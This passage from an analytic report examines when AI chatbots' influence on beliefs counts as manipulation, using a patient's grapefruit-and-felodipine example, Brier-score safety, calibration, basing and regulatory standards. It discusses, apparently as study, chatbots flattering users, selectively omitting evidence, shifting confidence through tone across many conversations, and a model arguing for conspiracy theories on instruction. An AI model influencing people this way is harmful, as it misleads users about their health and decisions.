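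Even if Deller is right about new beliefs, his argument doesn't necessarily apply to old ones. A diamond that passed the heat test in 1980 is still very probably a diamond, because hardly any moissanite, which also passes the test, was on sale then. Its owner has reason to doubt the result only if she doesn't know when the jeweller tested it. If Mara remembers that she got the explanation before AI arguments became widespread, or that it came from a source whose record she had checked, their spread gives her little reason to doubt it.

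### Measured changes in what people and chatbots read

The evidence on how much online text is already AI-written is patchy. *Slopaganda* cites a *Guardian* report that News Corp Australia was using generative AI to produce 3,000 local stories a week. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles published since 2020. The share of new articles it classified as mainly AI-written reached about half by late 2024, then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written articles can be accurate. Graphite also found that most of the articles that rank well in Google's results were still written by humans, so AI-written articles probably make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is published.

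Other people publish material for chatbots to repeat. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources on a question are scarce. If so, Mara's question is fairly well protected, because standard references cover felodipine, but a question about a new drug might not be.

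Answers also change when developers update their systems. In NewsGuard's yearly comparison, leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. They also went from declining 31% of questions to declining none, so part of the increase may come from answering questions they would once have avoided. The effect of changing the model is clearer in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which tested models that are now old. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly identified whether numbers were prime 84% of the time, and the June version did so 51% of the time.

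These changes can also make checking less useful. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn of feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on an ever narrower range of material, and they say these loops are already making that material more uniform. If Mara finds ten pages that agree with her chatbot, similar models may have written all ten, so the pages may not be independent checks. None of these figures measures how much of what patients read about their medicines is false.

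### Judging the influence then and the belief now

One way to handle beliefs that later lose their standing is to judge the influence and the belief separately, the influence at the time it occurs and the belief when the question is asked. This proposal is the report's own, based on the arguments about time, and the table applies it to Mara.

| What happened | The influence, at the time | Her belief, now |
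|---|---|---|
| Sound explanation, which she has forgotten | Proper | Still in good standing, if her memory is reliable |
| Sound explanation, but she now takes another tablet | Proper | False |
| Sound explanation, but she ignores news of the faulty database | Proper | Improperly held |
| Flattery, but she now relies on the leaflet | Improper | Well based |

These verdicts seem right. A doctor changing a prescription doesn't make the chatbot a manipulator, and Mara can't defend an outdated belief by saying it came from a good source.

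The proposal works less well when the influence has no clear end. If the chatbot reminds her about the juice every month, each reminder is a new influence, and after her prescription changes, the reminders mislead her. An auditor would have to judge each reminder by the information the system had or could have obtained when it sent it.

It also leaves out what the chatbot could foresee. Suppose Mara has mentioned that her doctor will switch her to another tablet next week. The chatbot correctly tells her that grapefruit juice doesn't mix with her current tablet, and says nothing about the new one. Although the statement is true and the explanation sound, Mara will predictably take it as advice for the coming months, and that belief is unsafe from the start. We can therefore fault the influence without waiting to see what happens, if we count what the chatbot led her to expect as well as what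 it said.

### What an AI that expects decay should do

The easiest precaution is for the chatbot to date its claims, for example by saying which version of the drug label it is quoting. A date helps Mara work out whether she learned something before a faulty update or a wave of fakes. But people forget dates as easily as sources, and she can't tell from a date what to look out for.

Saying what would overturn the claim would often be more useful. "Ask again if your doctor changes your tablet" links the belief to an event that Mara will notice, and she can act on it even after she has forgotten the enzyme. A reader commenting in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, recommends a similar practice on a larger scale, tracking where a claim came from and which evidence and reasoning it depends on. But a chatbot that listed every condition would bury the important one, so it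 should pick those that are likely to change and easy for the user to recognise.

Neither precaution helps with the faulty database, because Mara can't see it and the chatbot didn't foresee it. Only the developer can tell her about the error, and to do so it has to keep a record of what the chatbot told her about her health, which she may not want. A company could also use a correction channel to influence her further, as the breakfast-drink company would if it sent her a new story about grapefruit. It therefore seems reasonable to expect developers to offer corrections where an error could do serious harm, and to let users choose whether to receive them.

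If the developer finds the errors a year later and keeps quiet, its silence is a separate fault and doesn't make the original conversation manipulative. In the same way, a manufacturer that sold tablets it believed were sound is at fault if it later finds a defect and doesn't recall them.

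## Degrees of confidence: graded versions of both conditions

So far, Mara has either believed that grapefruit juice is a problem or not believed it. AI systems usually influence beliefs by smaller amounts. In the persuasion experiments, for example, people shifted by some points on a scale, on average.

Suppose a chatbot raises Mara's credence that the juice affects her tablet from 0.55 to 0.7. A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so we can't ask whether it could easily have been false. And if she is still too unsure to count as believing the claim, she has no belief whose basis we could examine.

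We can't judge her credences just by counting how often the claims she leans towards are true, because that ignores how confident she is. Tang shows why this matters in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days, but every day we give rain a credence of only 0.51. If it then rains every day for a month, every claim we leaned towards was true, even though 0.51 was far too low.

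### Average inaccuracy over close worlds

In *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, Konek suggests a graded version of safety, on which a person's credences amount to knowledge only if they "could not easily have been wildly inaccurate". A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For a credence *x*, the score is (*T* − *x*)², where *T* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Averaging it over close worlds gives a graded safety condition:

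When a person forms a credence from an AI system's output, that credence is safer the lower her average Brier score is across the close worlds where she asks the system the same question, or a neighbouring one, in the same way.

This definition is pieced together from several sources. The idea of accuracy that could not easily have been lost comes from Konek, but the averaging does not.

Let *p* be the claim that the juice affects Mara's tablet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her doctor could as easily have prescribed any of ten tablets, and that the juice affects nine of them. Then *p* is true in 90% of close worlds. Suppose also that her credence would have been the same whichever tablet she took. At 0.55, her average score is

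0.9 × (1 − 0.55)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.55)² = 0.2125.

| Her credence in *p* | Score if *p* is true | Score if *p* is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0981 |

Since *p* is true, a chatbot that moves Mara from 0.90 to 0.99 brings her closer to the truth. But it worsens her average score, because she would have been so badly wrong about the tenth tablet. *On Justified Credence* makes a related point about someone whose credence is higher than ideal. If the claim turns out to be true, she is more accurate than she would have been at the ideal credence, but in some sense she hasn't merited the extra accuracy.

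The result depends on squaring the error. If we measured the distance between her credence and the truth, a credence of 0.90 would have an average error of 0.18, 0.99 would average 0.108, and certainty would do best, at 0.10. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, rejects such measures because anyone using them would always expect to do better by moving her credence closer to 0 or 1. With the Brier score, a person expects to do best with the credence she already has.

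Averaging also handles this case better than a ban on large errors would. Suppose a credence were unsafe if its score rose above 0.3 in any close world. A credence of 0.90 would fail, because it scores 0.81 when *p* is false, but 0.5 would pass, because it scores 0.25 whether *p* is true or false. The rule would favour a chatbot that left Mara with no opinion. Konek also mentions the worry that nothing seems to determine where the limit should be.

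However, to take an average we have to say how much each close world counts, and Williamson, who separates safety from probability, would probably refuse. It also isn't settled which worlds to use. *Credal accuracy and knowledge* (2022) discusses a popular proposal to use the worlds that the person's knowledge doesn't rule out, which may not be the close ones. A tester would have to choose a sample of questions and defend the choice.

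### Letting the credence follow the AI

Mara's credence would actually differ in some close worlds, because the chatbot might have told her something else. The next table compares invented chatbots, still assuming that *p* is true in 90% of close worlds.

| Chatbot | Her credence if *p* is true | Her credence if *p* is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2125 |
| One-sided | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0981 |
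| Erratic | 0.81 or 0.99, at random | 0.81 or 0.99, at random | 0.0981 |
| Responsive | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |

If we judge only by what happened, the one-sided chatbot does better than the responsive one, because Mara ends up with 0.99 confidence in a true claim instead of 0.90. Over all the close worlds, however, her average score with the one-sided chatbot is almost ten times as bad as with the responsive one. The erratic chatbot leaves her confidence at 0.90 on average, but she scores worse than if it had stayed at 0.90 throughout, because the variation in her confidence is unrelated to her tablet.

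Awkwardly, the one-sided chatbot is still much better than none. It would have argued for *p* whatever the facts, but *p* is usually true, so pushing Mara towards it usually helps. Stable facts caused the same problem for ordinary safety, and testing neighbouring questions helps here too. If a tester asks equally often about tablets that the juice affects and tablets that it doesn't, a constant credence of 0.99 has an average squared error of 0.4901, while a constant 0.55 has one of 0.2525. On that test, Mara would have done better not to ask the one-sided chatbot.

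### Reliability for credences

Dunn argues that an average Brier score is the wrong measure of reliability. Suppose that whenever a birdwatcher sees a blue patch in a tree, she has a credence of 0.95 that it is a blue jay, and she is right 95% of the time. When she sees a red patch, she has a credence of 0.70 that it is a cardinal, and she is right 70% of the time, because some red patches are berries. Both credences fit her evidence, but their average Brier scores are 0.0475 for the blue jays and 0.21 for the cardinals, where lower is better. If her credence for the blue jays had been only 0.60, her average would have been 0.17, which is better than her score for the cardinals even though 0.60 is far too low.

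We can therefore use the average score to compare two chatbots on the same questions, but not to fairly compare one chatbot's answers to easy questions with its answers to hard ones.

Dunn proposes to measure reliability by calibration instead. A way of forming credences is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the claims that receive a credence of 0.7 are true, 90% of those that receive 0.9 are true, and so on. Calibration is one of two components of the Brier score. The other, refinement, improves as the credences separate true claims from false ones more completely. For Mara's constant credence of 0.99, the calibration component is (0.9 − 0.99)² = 0.0081 and the refinement component is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.0981.

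Dunn also counts credences that the person would have formed in nearby situations. In his example, a professor lies to every other student who asks him a question on a given day. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so she has always heard the truth, but asking him is still unreliable.

Judging credences by calibration alone can favour uninformative ones. Suppose 60% of a clinic's patients take a tablet that the juice affects. A chatbot that left every patient with a credence of 0.6, without asking about the tablet, would be perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Dunn gives the example of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of them broken. One method assigns every patient a credence of 0.7 that the finger is broken. A second method also considers pain. It assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in a lot of pain, of whom 45 have a broken finger, and 0.5 to the other 50, of whom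 25 do. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but a doctor would prefer the second, which has the better refinement score (0.17 against 0.21).

Dunn accepts this consequence. He compares such credences to the belief, on seeing a tiger charge, that either a tiger is charging or it isn't. That belief is perfectly reliable, and its fault is being uninformative. This seems right as an account of reliability, but a developer that audited its chatbot only for calibration could improve the audit's result by making the chatbot's answers vaguer.

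Tang thinks calibration isn't enough for a credence to be justified, because a person can be calibrated while ignoring evidence. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days could announce a 20% chance every morning without looking at the latest data. On Tang's account, a credence is justified if it is close to the claim's objective probability given the ground the person bases the credence on, and if she has no fuller ground that would give a different probability. That explains why Mara shouldn't ignore news of the faulty database.

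Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, argues that Dunn's and Tang's approaches agree about which credences are justified if we describe the method of forming a credence by its ground, as Comesaña does, and treat Tang's demand for the fullest ground as a separate matter of propositional justification. In his example, Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Only Aafira's credence is justified, because she relies on her experience that about nine in ten days like today have been followed by a sunny one, while Halim relies on wishful thinking.

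But Pettigrew thinks neither account explains why we should want justified credences. Calibration is too easy to achieve to be the goal, since anyone who gives 0.5 to every claim and to its negation is perfectly calibrated, whatever the facts. He argues instead that a credence has the highest expected accuracy when it matches the objective probability given its ground. This supports using the Brier score to judge a chatbot on a fixed set of questions, even if Dunn is right that the score doesn't measure reliability.

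Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, objects that Tang's account doesn't properly explain how justification comes in degrees. This matters for a graded test, which has to measure how much worse a credence of 0.99 is than one of 0.95 when both are too high.

### Knowledge carried by credences

Sarah Moss goes further and argues that a credence can itself be knowledge. Konek gives the example of Amy, who rings the post office and hears that her parcel was probably delivered. She becomes fairly confident that it was, without believing it outright, and it seems natural to say she knows that it was probably delivered.

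Moss holds that a well-calibrated credence can fall short of knowledge. *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane, 2019) describes her case of a rodeo where 60% of the spectators climbed the fence to avoid paying. The figure justifies a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, a spectator, climbed it. But Moss denies that we know he is 60% likely to have done so, because we can't rule out that he is an exception. The clinic's chatbot gives patients the same kind of credence, since it tells them only about patients in general, not about their own tablets.

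If credences can be knowledge, they presumably have to be safe. Pavese (2020) explains in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* that, on Moss's simple account, someone safely believes that rain is likely if she could not easily have believed it when rain was not likely.

MacFarlane doubts that this makes sense for claims about likelihood. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin and we haven't seen the result. In a close world, it landed tails. Is it 50% likely, in that world, that it landed heads? Moss replies that this depends on how we describe the world. If we describe it as the one where the coin landed tails, the answer is no, but if we describe it as the one where somebody tossed the coin a bit harder, the answer is yes. MacFarlane objects that a sceptic could then stop people from knowing that their lottery ticket has probably lost, just by describing the world in which it won. He suggests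 that Moss look for a different condition to rule out luck.

Average inaccuracy avoids his objection because it depends only on whether the coin landed heads in another world and how confident the person was, not on whether a likelihood is true there. But we can no longer use it to determine whether she knows anything.

Konek argues that avoiding luck isn't enough either, because credences can be safe without coming from any skill, as Temp's beliefs about the temperature are. On Konek's view, credences can be knowledge only if the person's evidence explains their accuracy to the greatest degree possible. Two doctors, Jim and Betsy, see the same patient with chest pain. Betsy keeps an open mind until the tests come back, while Jim starts with a hunch that the cause is hyperventilation. Both end up confident that the cause is hyperventilation, and they are right. Jim is slightly more accurate,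 but his accuracy is due more to his hunch and less to the tests than Betsy's is.

The Brier score alone would favour Jim. It would also favour Mara if the explanation raised her credence in a true claim and flattery then raised it further, so we also need to ask how much of her confidence came from the explanation.

### Splitting a shift by its causes

A natural way to grade basing is to remove the argument and see how much of the shift disappears. Suppose groups of people like Mara all start at a credence of 0.50, and each group talks to a different version of a chatbot. The table gives invented figures for their average credences afterwards.

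| | Warm tone | Flat tone |
|---|---|---|
| **With the argument** | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| **Without the argument** | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The full version moves people by 30 points. Removing the argument reduces the shift to 5 points, a drop of 25 points, or 83%. Removing the warmth instead reduces the shift by 15 points, or 50%. These shares add up to 133%, so we can't conclude that the argument was responsible for 83% of the shift and the warmth for the other 17%.

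The shares add up to more than 100% because the argument and the warmth interact. The argument alone moves people by 15 points and the warmth alone by 5, which leaves 10 points that appear only when people get both. Removing either one takes away those 10 points, so we count them twice. If either cause would nearly have been enough by itself, as in the earlier example with four groups of 100 people, the shares add up to less than 100%.

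The 10 shared points belong with the argument if the warmth only kept people reading, but not if it replaced evidence. Researchers could test the participants' understanding to see which is more likely. Dividing the points equally would give the argument 20 and the warmth 10. These shares would add up, but we couldn't use them to tell what the warmth did.

The split also depends on the scale used to measure confidence. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and one from 0.89 to 0.99 are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the second by about 12, so the second needs much stronger evidence. Measuring in points can therefore produce part of an apparent interaction, but it doesn't explain all of the interaction in this example. If the argument and the warmth had each multiplied the odds by as much together as they did alone, people's confidence would have reached only about 0.69, not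 0.80.

The part of the shift that remains without the argument isn't always badly based, because some of it may come from justified trust in the chatbot's record. And an argument can move people too far. If the explanation supports a credence of 0.90 and Mara comes away at 0.99, the whole shift might disappear without the argument, but nothing supports the last nine points. Tang quotes Hume's remark that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". A graded basing condition needs to include that idea:

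An AI system's influence on a person's confidence in a claim is well based to the degree that the change in confidence depends on considerations that support the claim and is no larger than those considerations justify.

This condition is also a construction. Like the earlier basing condition, it has to leave her to judge what the considerations support, since an implant could produce exactly the right degree of confidence.

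### How much badly based movement is too much

Banning all badly based movement would be too strict, for the reason McCain gives about mixed causes. Limiting the share of a shift that can be badly based doesn't work well either. If warmth moves Mara by one point and nothing else moves her, the whole shift is badly based, but her confidence has barely changed. If an argument moves her by 40 points and flattery by another 20, only a third of the shift is badly based, but the flattery alone could change what she does.

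Another option is to ask whether the badly based part made her cross a threshold that matters. Pettigrew, following Kenny Easwaran, gives a formula for one such threshold. If being right has value *R*, being wrong has value −*W*, and suspending judgement has value 0, then believing a claim has the highest expected value when its probability is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). If being wrong is four times as bad as being right is good, the threshold is 0.8. If Mara applies it to her own credence, a rise from 0.78 to 0.81 due to flattery makes her believe the claim, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 due to flattery doesn't.

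This seems to measure the consequences well but to be a poor test of the influence itself. It would make the same compliment legitimate for a patient whose confidence started at 0.50 and illegitimate for one whose confidence started at 0.78, even though the chatbot treated them identically and might know neither figure.

There may be no exact limit. Tang argues that vagueness is no objection to a theory of justified credence, because our ordinary notion of justification is vague too. A credence might have to be within 0.01 of the right probability in a strict context, but only within 0.1 in a relaxed one. Similarly, a developer could tolerate a larger effect from tone when its chatbot recommends films than when it discusses medicines. The developer should choose the limit before testing, as with the description of the method.

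### Whether to add small shifts together

A persuader can get around any limit on single shifts by making many small ones. Suppose a developer allows up to two points of badly based change per conversation. Mara's credence starts at 0.50, and the chatbot's warmth multiplies her odds by 1.05 in each of 40 conversations. The first conversation moves her by about 1.2 points, and no later one moves her more. Every conversation passes, but by the end her odds have risen about sevenfold and her credence is about 0.88, a shift of 38 points for no good reason.

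It therefore seems right to combine shifts that come from the same system and concern the same claim. The total should be the difference between Mara's credence now and what it would have been without any of the badly based influence. Adding up the shifts measured after each conversation could exaggerate the effect, because some shifts fade and opposite shifts may cancel out. A chatbot that flatters Mara into a claim on Monday and out of it on Tuesday has still influenced her badly twice, even if her credence ends up where it started.

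Adding up shifts in confidence across sources is harder to defend. If a chatbot, a friend and an advertisement each move her by one point, she may be poorly placed to judge the claim, but no single source is responsible for all three points. The exception is a company that controls several of the sources, such as a chatbot and the adverts beside it.

Small shifts can also add up across people. Suppose a million users have credences spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a chatbot's tone raises each credence by 0.01. About 10,000 users will cross any given threshold, such as 0.8. Hardly any user has much to complain about, and nobody could identify the 10,000 from their conversations. The total matters for judging the developer, which chose the tone for everyone, but it doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated any particular user.

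A developer can measure both kinds of accumulation by giving a random group of users a plainer version of the AI for several months and comparing their credences with those of other users. A test of single conversations would miss most of the effect on Mara, because each conversation shifts her credence by only about one point.

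## Judging influence by its results or by whether it bypasses reasoning

A developer that has measured how far its chatbot's tone shifts people's confidence still has to decide whether the shift is manipulation. Some philosophers who write about manipulation use a belief-outcome criterion, which judges influence by the beliefs it produces. Others prefer an agency-bypassing account, which counts influence as manipulative when it bypasses or subverts the person's reasoning. Philosophers in this field rarely use safety or basing to decide whether influence is manipulative.

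Safety and basing lie between these two approaches. Safety concerns results, including the results the same method would have had in other close worlds. Basing concerns how a person came to hold a belief, but mainly the part of that process inside the person.

### What people would believe with all the information

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a belief-outcome criterion for AI systems. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choices away from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

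Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara's credence that the juice affects her tablet is 0.55, and that it would be 0.70 if she had read everything. An answer that moves her to 0.65 isn't deceptive. Answers that move her to 0.40 or 0.90 are deceptive, because they leave her 0.30 or 0.20 away from 0.70, and she started only 0.15 away.

Tarsney's definition leaves out the AI's beliefs and intentions because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any, and because it would be hard to find out what they are. An AI that persuades voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. The definition also covers true statements that mislead. In one of Tarsney's examples, a carmaker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a more credible organisation gave an award to a competitor.

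Tarsney rejects as paternalistic the simpler criterion of whether people's beliefs match the truth, or what the evidence supports. An AI that aimed only to leave people with justified beliefs might hide evidence about side effects to keep them believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Somebody would also have to decide which beliefs were justified, and AI systems would in effect promote the opinions of their developers or regulators. McKenna's *Sophistry on steroids?* raises a related problem. If a rule allows AI persuasion only for true conclusions, people who distrust a new vaccine will think that a chatbot promoting it breaks the rule. Tarsney's definition can be applied without first settling who is right about the vaccine.

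Avoiding paternalism has a drawback, however, because semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee that people reason well. Suppose a man believes that the moon landing was faked, and would still believe it after a month of reading because doctored photographs would confuse him. If a chatbot changes his mind in ten minutes by answering his objections in a sensible order, it counts as deceiving him, because it moves him away from the belief he would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney could reply that the definition concerns what a statement tends to do, and that such people are rare. That may be good enough for rating a chatbot over many users, but it gives the wrong result for this conversation.

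The definition also takes a lot of work to apply. Testers would have to compare people's beliefs before they used a system, afterwards, and under something close to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model, and companies can cheaply make new variants. He therefore suggests "defensive systems", which are AI systems that add context to what other AI systems write. He also suggests rules requiring AI-generated content to come with the model version, the prompt and the unedited output. The prompt would be especially useful to Mara because it could show her what the breakfast-drink company had told its chatbot to argue.

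### Going around or subverting reason

If we extend Tarsney's test from statements to devices, the implant that gives Mara true beliefs about her tablet passes easily. On an account that defines manipulation as bypassing a person's agency, the implant is clearly manipulative. But Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that every version of the view that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities misses some cases.

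If "bypass" means that reasoning plays no part, the view covers brainwashing but little else. Gorin describes a politician who privately doubts the truth of Scripture but quotes it to win religious voters. His plan works only because they can infer that someone who quotes it probably shares their values.

Another proposal is that manipulators create states of mind that interfere with reasoning, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Gorin's counterexample is a doctor who thinks a treatment would be wasted on his patient. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of telling her that 90% do, and she turns it down. He has exploited a weakness already in her reasoning without creating a state of mind that interferes with it.

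On a broader version, manipulation stops our rational capacities from doing their job, which is to guide us by whatever good reasons there are. Gorin's counterexample is a candidate called Green who cares only about global warming. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she takes the most popular position on every other issue and argues persuasively for each. If those positions are right, people vote for her for good reasons, but Gorin thinks she has still manipulated them.

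This shows that good arguments can be tools of manipulation. But some of the voters' beliefs may still be faulty. Many of them presumably believe, falsely, that Green is running because she wants to carry out the policies she defends. In "Trust Me", a man gives a woman sound advice for two months to prepare for a lie. Gorin adds that the man has to leave the country before he can tell it. Her belief that he won't lie to her is therefore true, but it isn't safe, because he could easily have stayed and lied. Safety can therefore explain what is wrong with her trust even though her reasoning was good and her belief was true.

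The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a more general problem with agency-bypassing accounts. Accounts that cover only influences as powerful as hypnosis in films leave out charm and guilt trips, while accounts that cover every non-rational influence include dressing smartly for an interview and showing smokers a picture of a diseased lung. We could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but deciding which ones is close to the question we started with.

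### Manipulation as inducing mistakes

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle argued that manipulators, whether they use deception or pressure, try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for example, and emotions should fit the situation. The ideals that count are the manipulator's own, so a person who sincerely passes on a falsehood isn't manipulating anyone.

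Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that this excuses people with terrible ideals. In one example, a racist school principal thinks that a student from an oppressed group ought to fear the principal's group, and he tries to frighten her when he speaks to her. In another, Egon believes that other people's ideal state is whatever serves his interests, so on Noggle's 1996 account he can never manipulate anybody for his own benefit. The account is awkward for AI too. If a chatbot has no ideals, it can't lead people away from them, and if its training has given it something like the ideal that users should agree with it, it may resemble Egon.

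In a 2025 book, Noggle defends what he calls the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this account, trickery gives people a faulty state of mind, while pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about whether all manipulative pressure works this way. It also raises the question of whether the badness of a mistake can explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

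What this account implies about beliefs depends on what counts as a mistake. If only false beliefs are mistakes, the account is close to a belief-outcome criterion. If believing something for a bad reason is also a mistake, the account is closer to the basing condition.

### Five cases compared

In *implanted truth*, the device gives Mara only the right answer. In *selected facts*, her tablet doesn't interact with the juice, but a chatbot convinces her that it does by accurately describing three trials that found an effect and leaving out 17 others.

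The third case comes from *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023). In what Breakey calls rational manipulation, a persuader argues for a claim she believes to be true and justified, but leaves out a fact because the listener might wrongly take it as important evidence against the claim. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Suppose a chatbot gives Mara a sound argument about felodipine but doesn't mention one small study that found no effect because the researchers had used very weak juice.

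In *honest error*, a chatbot argues carefully from the published trials but reaches a false conclusion. In *emotional appeal*, it explains the enzyme correctly and adds a true story about a patient who fainted on the stairs. We assume that the system is reliable in the cases where the conclusion is true.

| Case | Semi-ideal beliefs | Bypass or subvert | Inducing a mistake | Safety | Basing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
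| Implanted truth | Passes | Fails | Passes, if only false beliefs are mistakes | Passes | Fails |
| Selected facts | Fails | Fails only on a broad reading | Fails | Fails | Disputable |
| Rational manipulation | Passes, unless the study would mislead her anyway | Disputable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Honest error | Passes, if no available evidence reveals the error | Passes | Passes, if the persuader must see the mistake | Fails | Passes |
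| Emotional appeal | Passes | Fails on a strict reading | Passes, if the fear fits the danger | Passes | Passes, unless fear replaces the reasons |

The tests disagree about the implant because some of them ignore how Mara came to her belief. Tarsney ignores it because people may accept a very trustworthy system's advice without deliberating, and this need not be wrong. That is a good reason in the case of advice, but Mara can decide whether to trust an adviser, and the implant gives her no such choice. Tarsney's definition does concern the beliefs she would endorse as appropriate in her actual circumstances. If she thought it inappropriate to be certain of something for no reason, the implant would fail Tarsney's test after all, but only because she had applied something like the basing condition herself.

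When the chatbot selects the facts, everything Mara reads is true and she may reason from it well. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, gives a similar example, a historian who defends a favourite figure by choosing only flattering facts. The historian may be engaging in rational persuasion but is clearly being manipulative. Mara's belief looks well based if we consider only the three trials, but not if we also consider how the chatbot chose them, and we should consider both when judging the influence.

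Rational manipulation is the most troublesome case for the two conditions, because Mara's belief is safe and well based, yet Breakey still thinks the chatbot has wronged her. He gives three reasons. She presumably wants to judge all the evidence she would find relevant, so she hasn't consented to the omission. The chatbot has also replaced her judgement with its own. Finally, the choices she makes because of the belief are less her own.

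Breakey also points out that such a belief is fragile. If Mara comes across the study later, she will have no answer to it, and she may stop trusting the chatbot about other things. Safety doesn't capture this fragility, because giving up a true belief isn't the same as holding a false one. The basing condition doesn't capture it either, because it requires the system to leave her to judge what the considerations support, and she did judge the ones she was given.

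We could extend the condition to forbid the system from withholding evidence in order to control her judgement. It wouldn't have to mention everything. Breakey accepts that persuaders may leave things out for lack of time or space, and that people know to expect one-sided arguments from lawyers and salespeople. Users of a shop's chatbot should probably expect them too, but users of a general assistant may not. It is hard to tell why a chatbot left something out of a short answer, but a tester could ask for a much longer one. If the longer answer described every minor study except the inconvenient one, lack of space would be unlikely to be the reason.

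Tarsney's test gives an odd result in this case. If Mara would see through the weak study after reading everything, the omission only brings her to the right answer sooner, so it passes. If the study would still confuse her, the omission moves her away from the belief she would endorse, so it fails. Breakey's objections apply in both cases.

In the honest-error case, safety counts against Mara's belief simply because the belief is false, which is why judging the type of influence seemed better. Tarsney's test is another way to avoid this problem. If all the published trials were misleading, the chatbot passes, because Mara would have been wrong under semi-ideal conditions too. But if the chatbot had repeated a misprint that other reference books would have exposed, its statement might count as deceptive even though it acted honestly. That is acceptable if "deceptive" is only a label that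 helps regulators find misleading statements, but unfair if it is an accusation.

The emotional appeal is a problem for agency-bypassing accounts because frightening someone isn't the same as giving her an argument. McKenna argues that a change of mind can be rational even if the method of persuasion isn't. A film of a factory farm with almost no narration can give viewers moral reasons that nobody states. Describing climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity may remove an obstacle that kept them from considering the evidence fairly. By the same reasoning, fear or a friendly manner is harmless if it makes Mara read the explanation more carefully, but not if it replaces reasons.

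### The standards in use

Official documents and company rules combine these tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence with contributions from over 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. It classes "influence and manipulation" as malicious use, alongside crime and cyberattacks, but treats "risks to human autonomy" as a systemic risk. The malicious-use category depends mainly on what the people using an AI system are trying to do, which none of the five tests measures directly. It doesn't easily cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter people without anyone wanting it to. The autonomy category is closer to an agency-bypassing account.

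The European Union's AI Act sets a narrower, legally binding standard. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that are intended to distort people's behaviour or have that effect. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

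The Act's ban therefore depends on both the method of influence and its result, but the result that matters is harm, not false belief. An implant that stopped Mara from drinking grapefruit juice with felodipine would probably fall outside this ban, because it would protect her health. Requiring both makes sense for a law with heavy fines, since it spares ordinary advertising. But a developer could obey the ban and still influence people in ways that fail the basing condition.

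Some developers ask more of their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models requires them to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules are close to the basing condition. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Rational manipulation fails Breakey's similar "sunlight test" because it wouldn't work if the listener knew about it.

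OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. That would rule out selected facts and rational manipulation, at least when the agenda is the model's own. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is mostly a test of results, because the threshold the company added in September 2025 covers models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations.

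These documents describe how developers want models to behave, but models don't always behave that way. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, nearly always argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to.

### Manipulating people into knowledge

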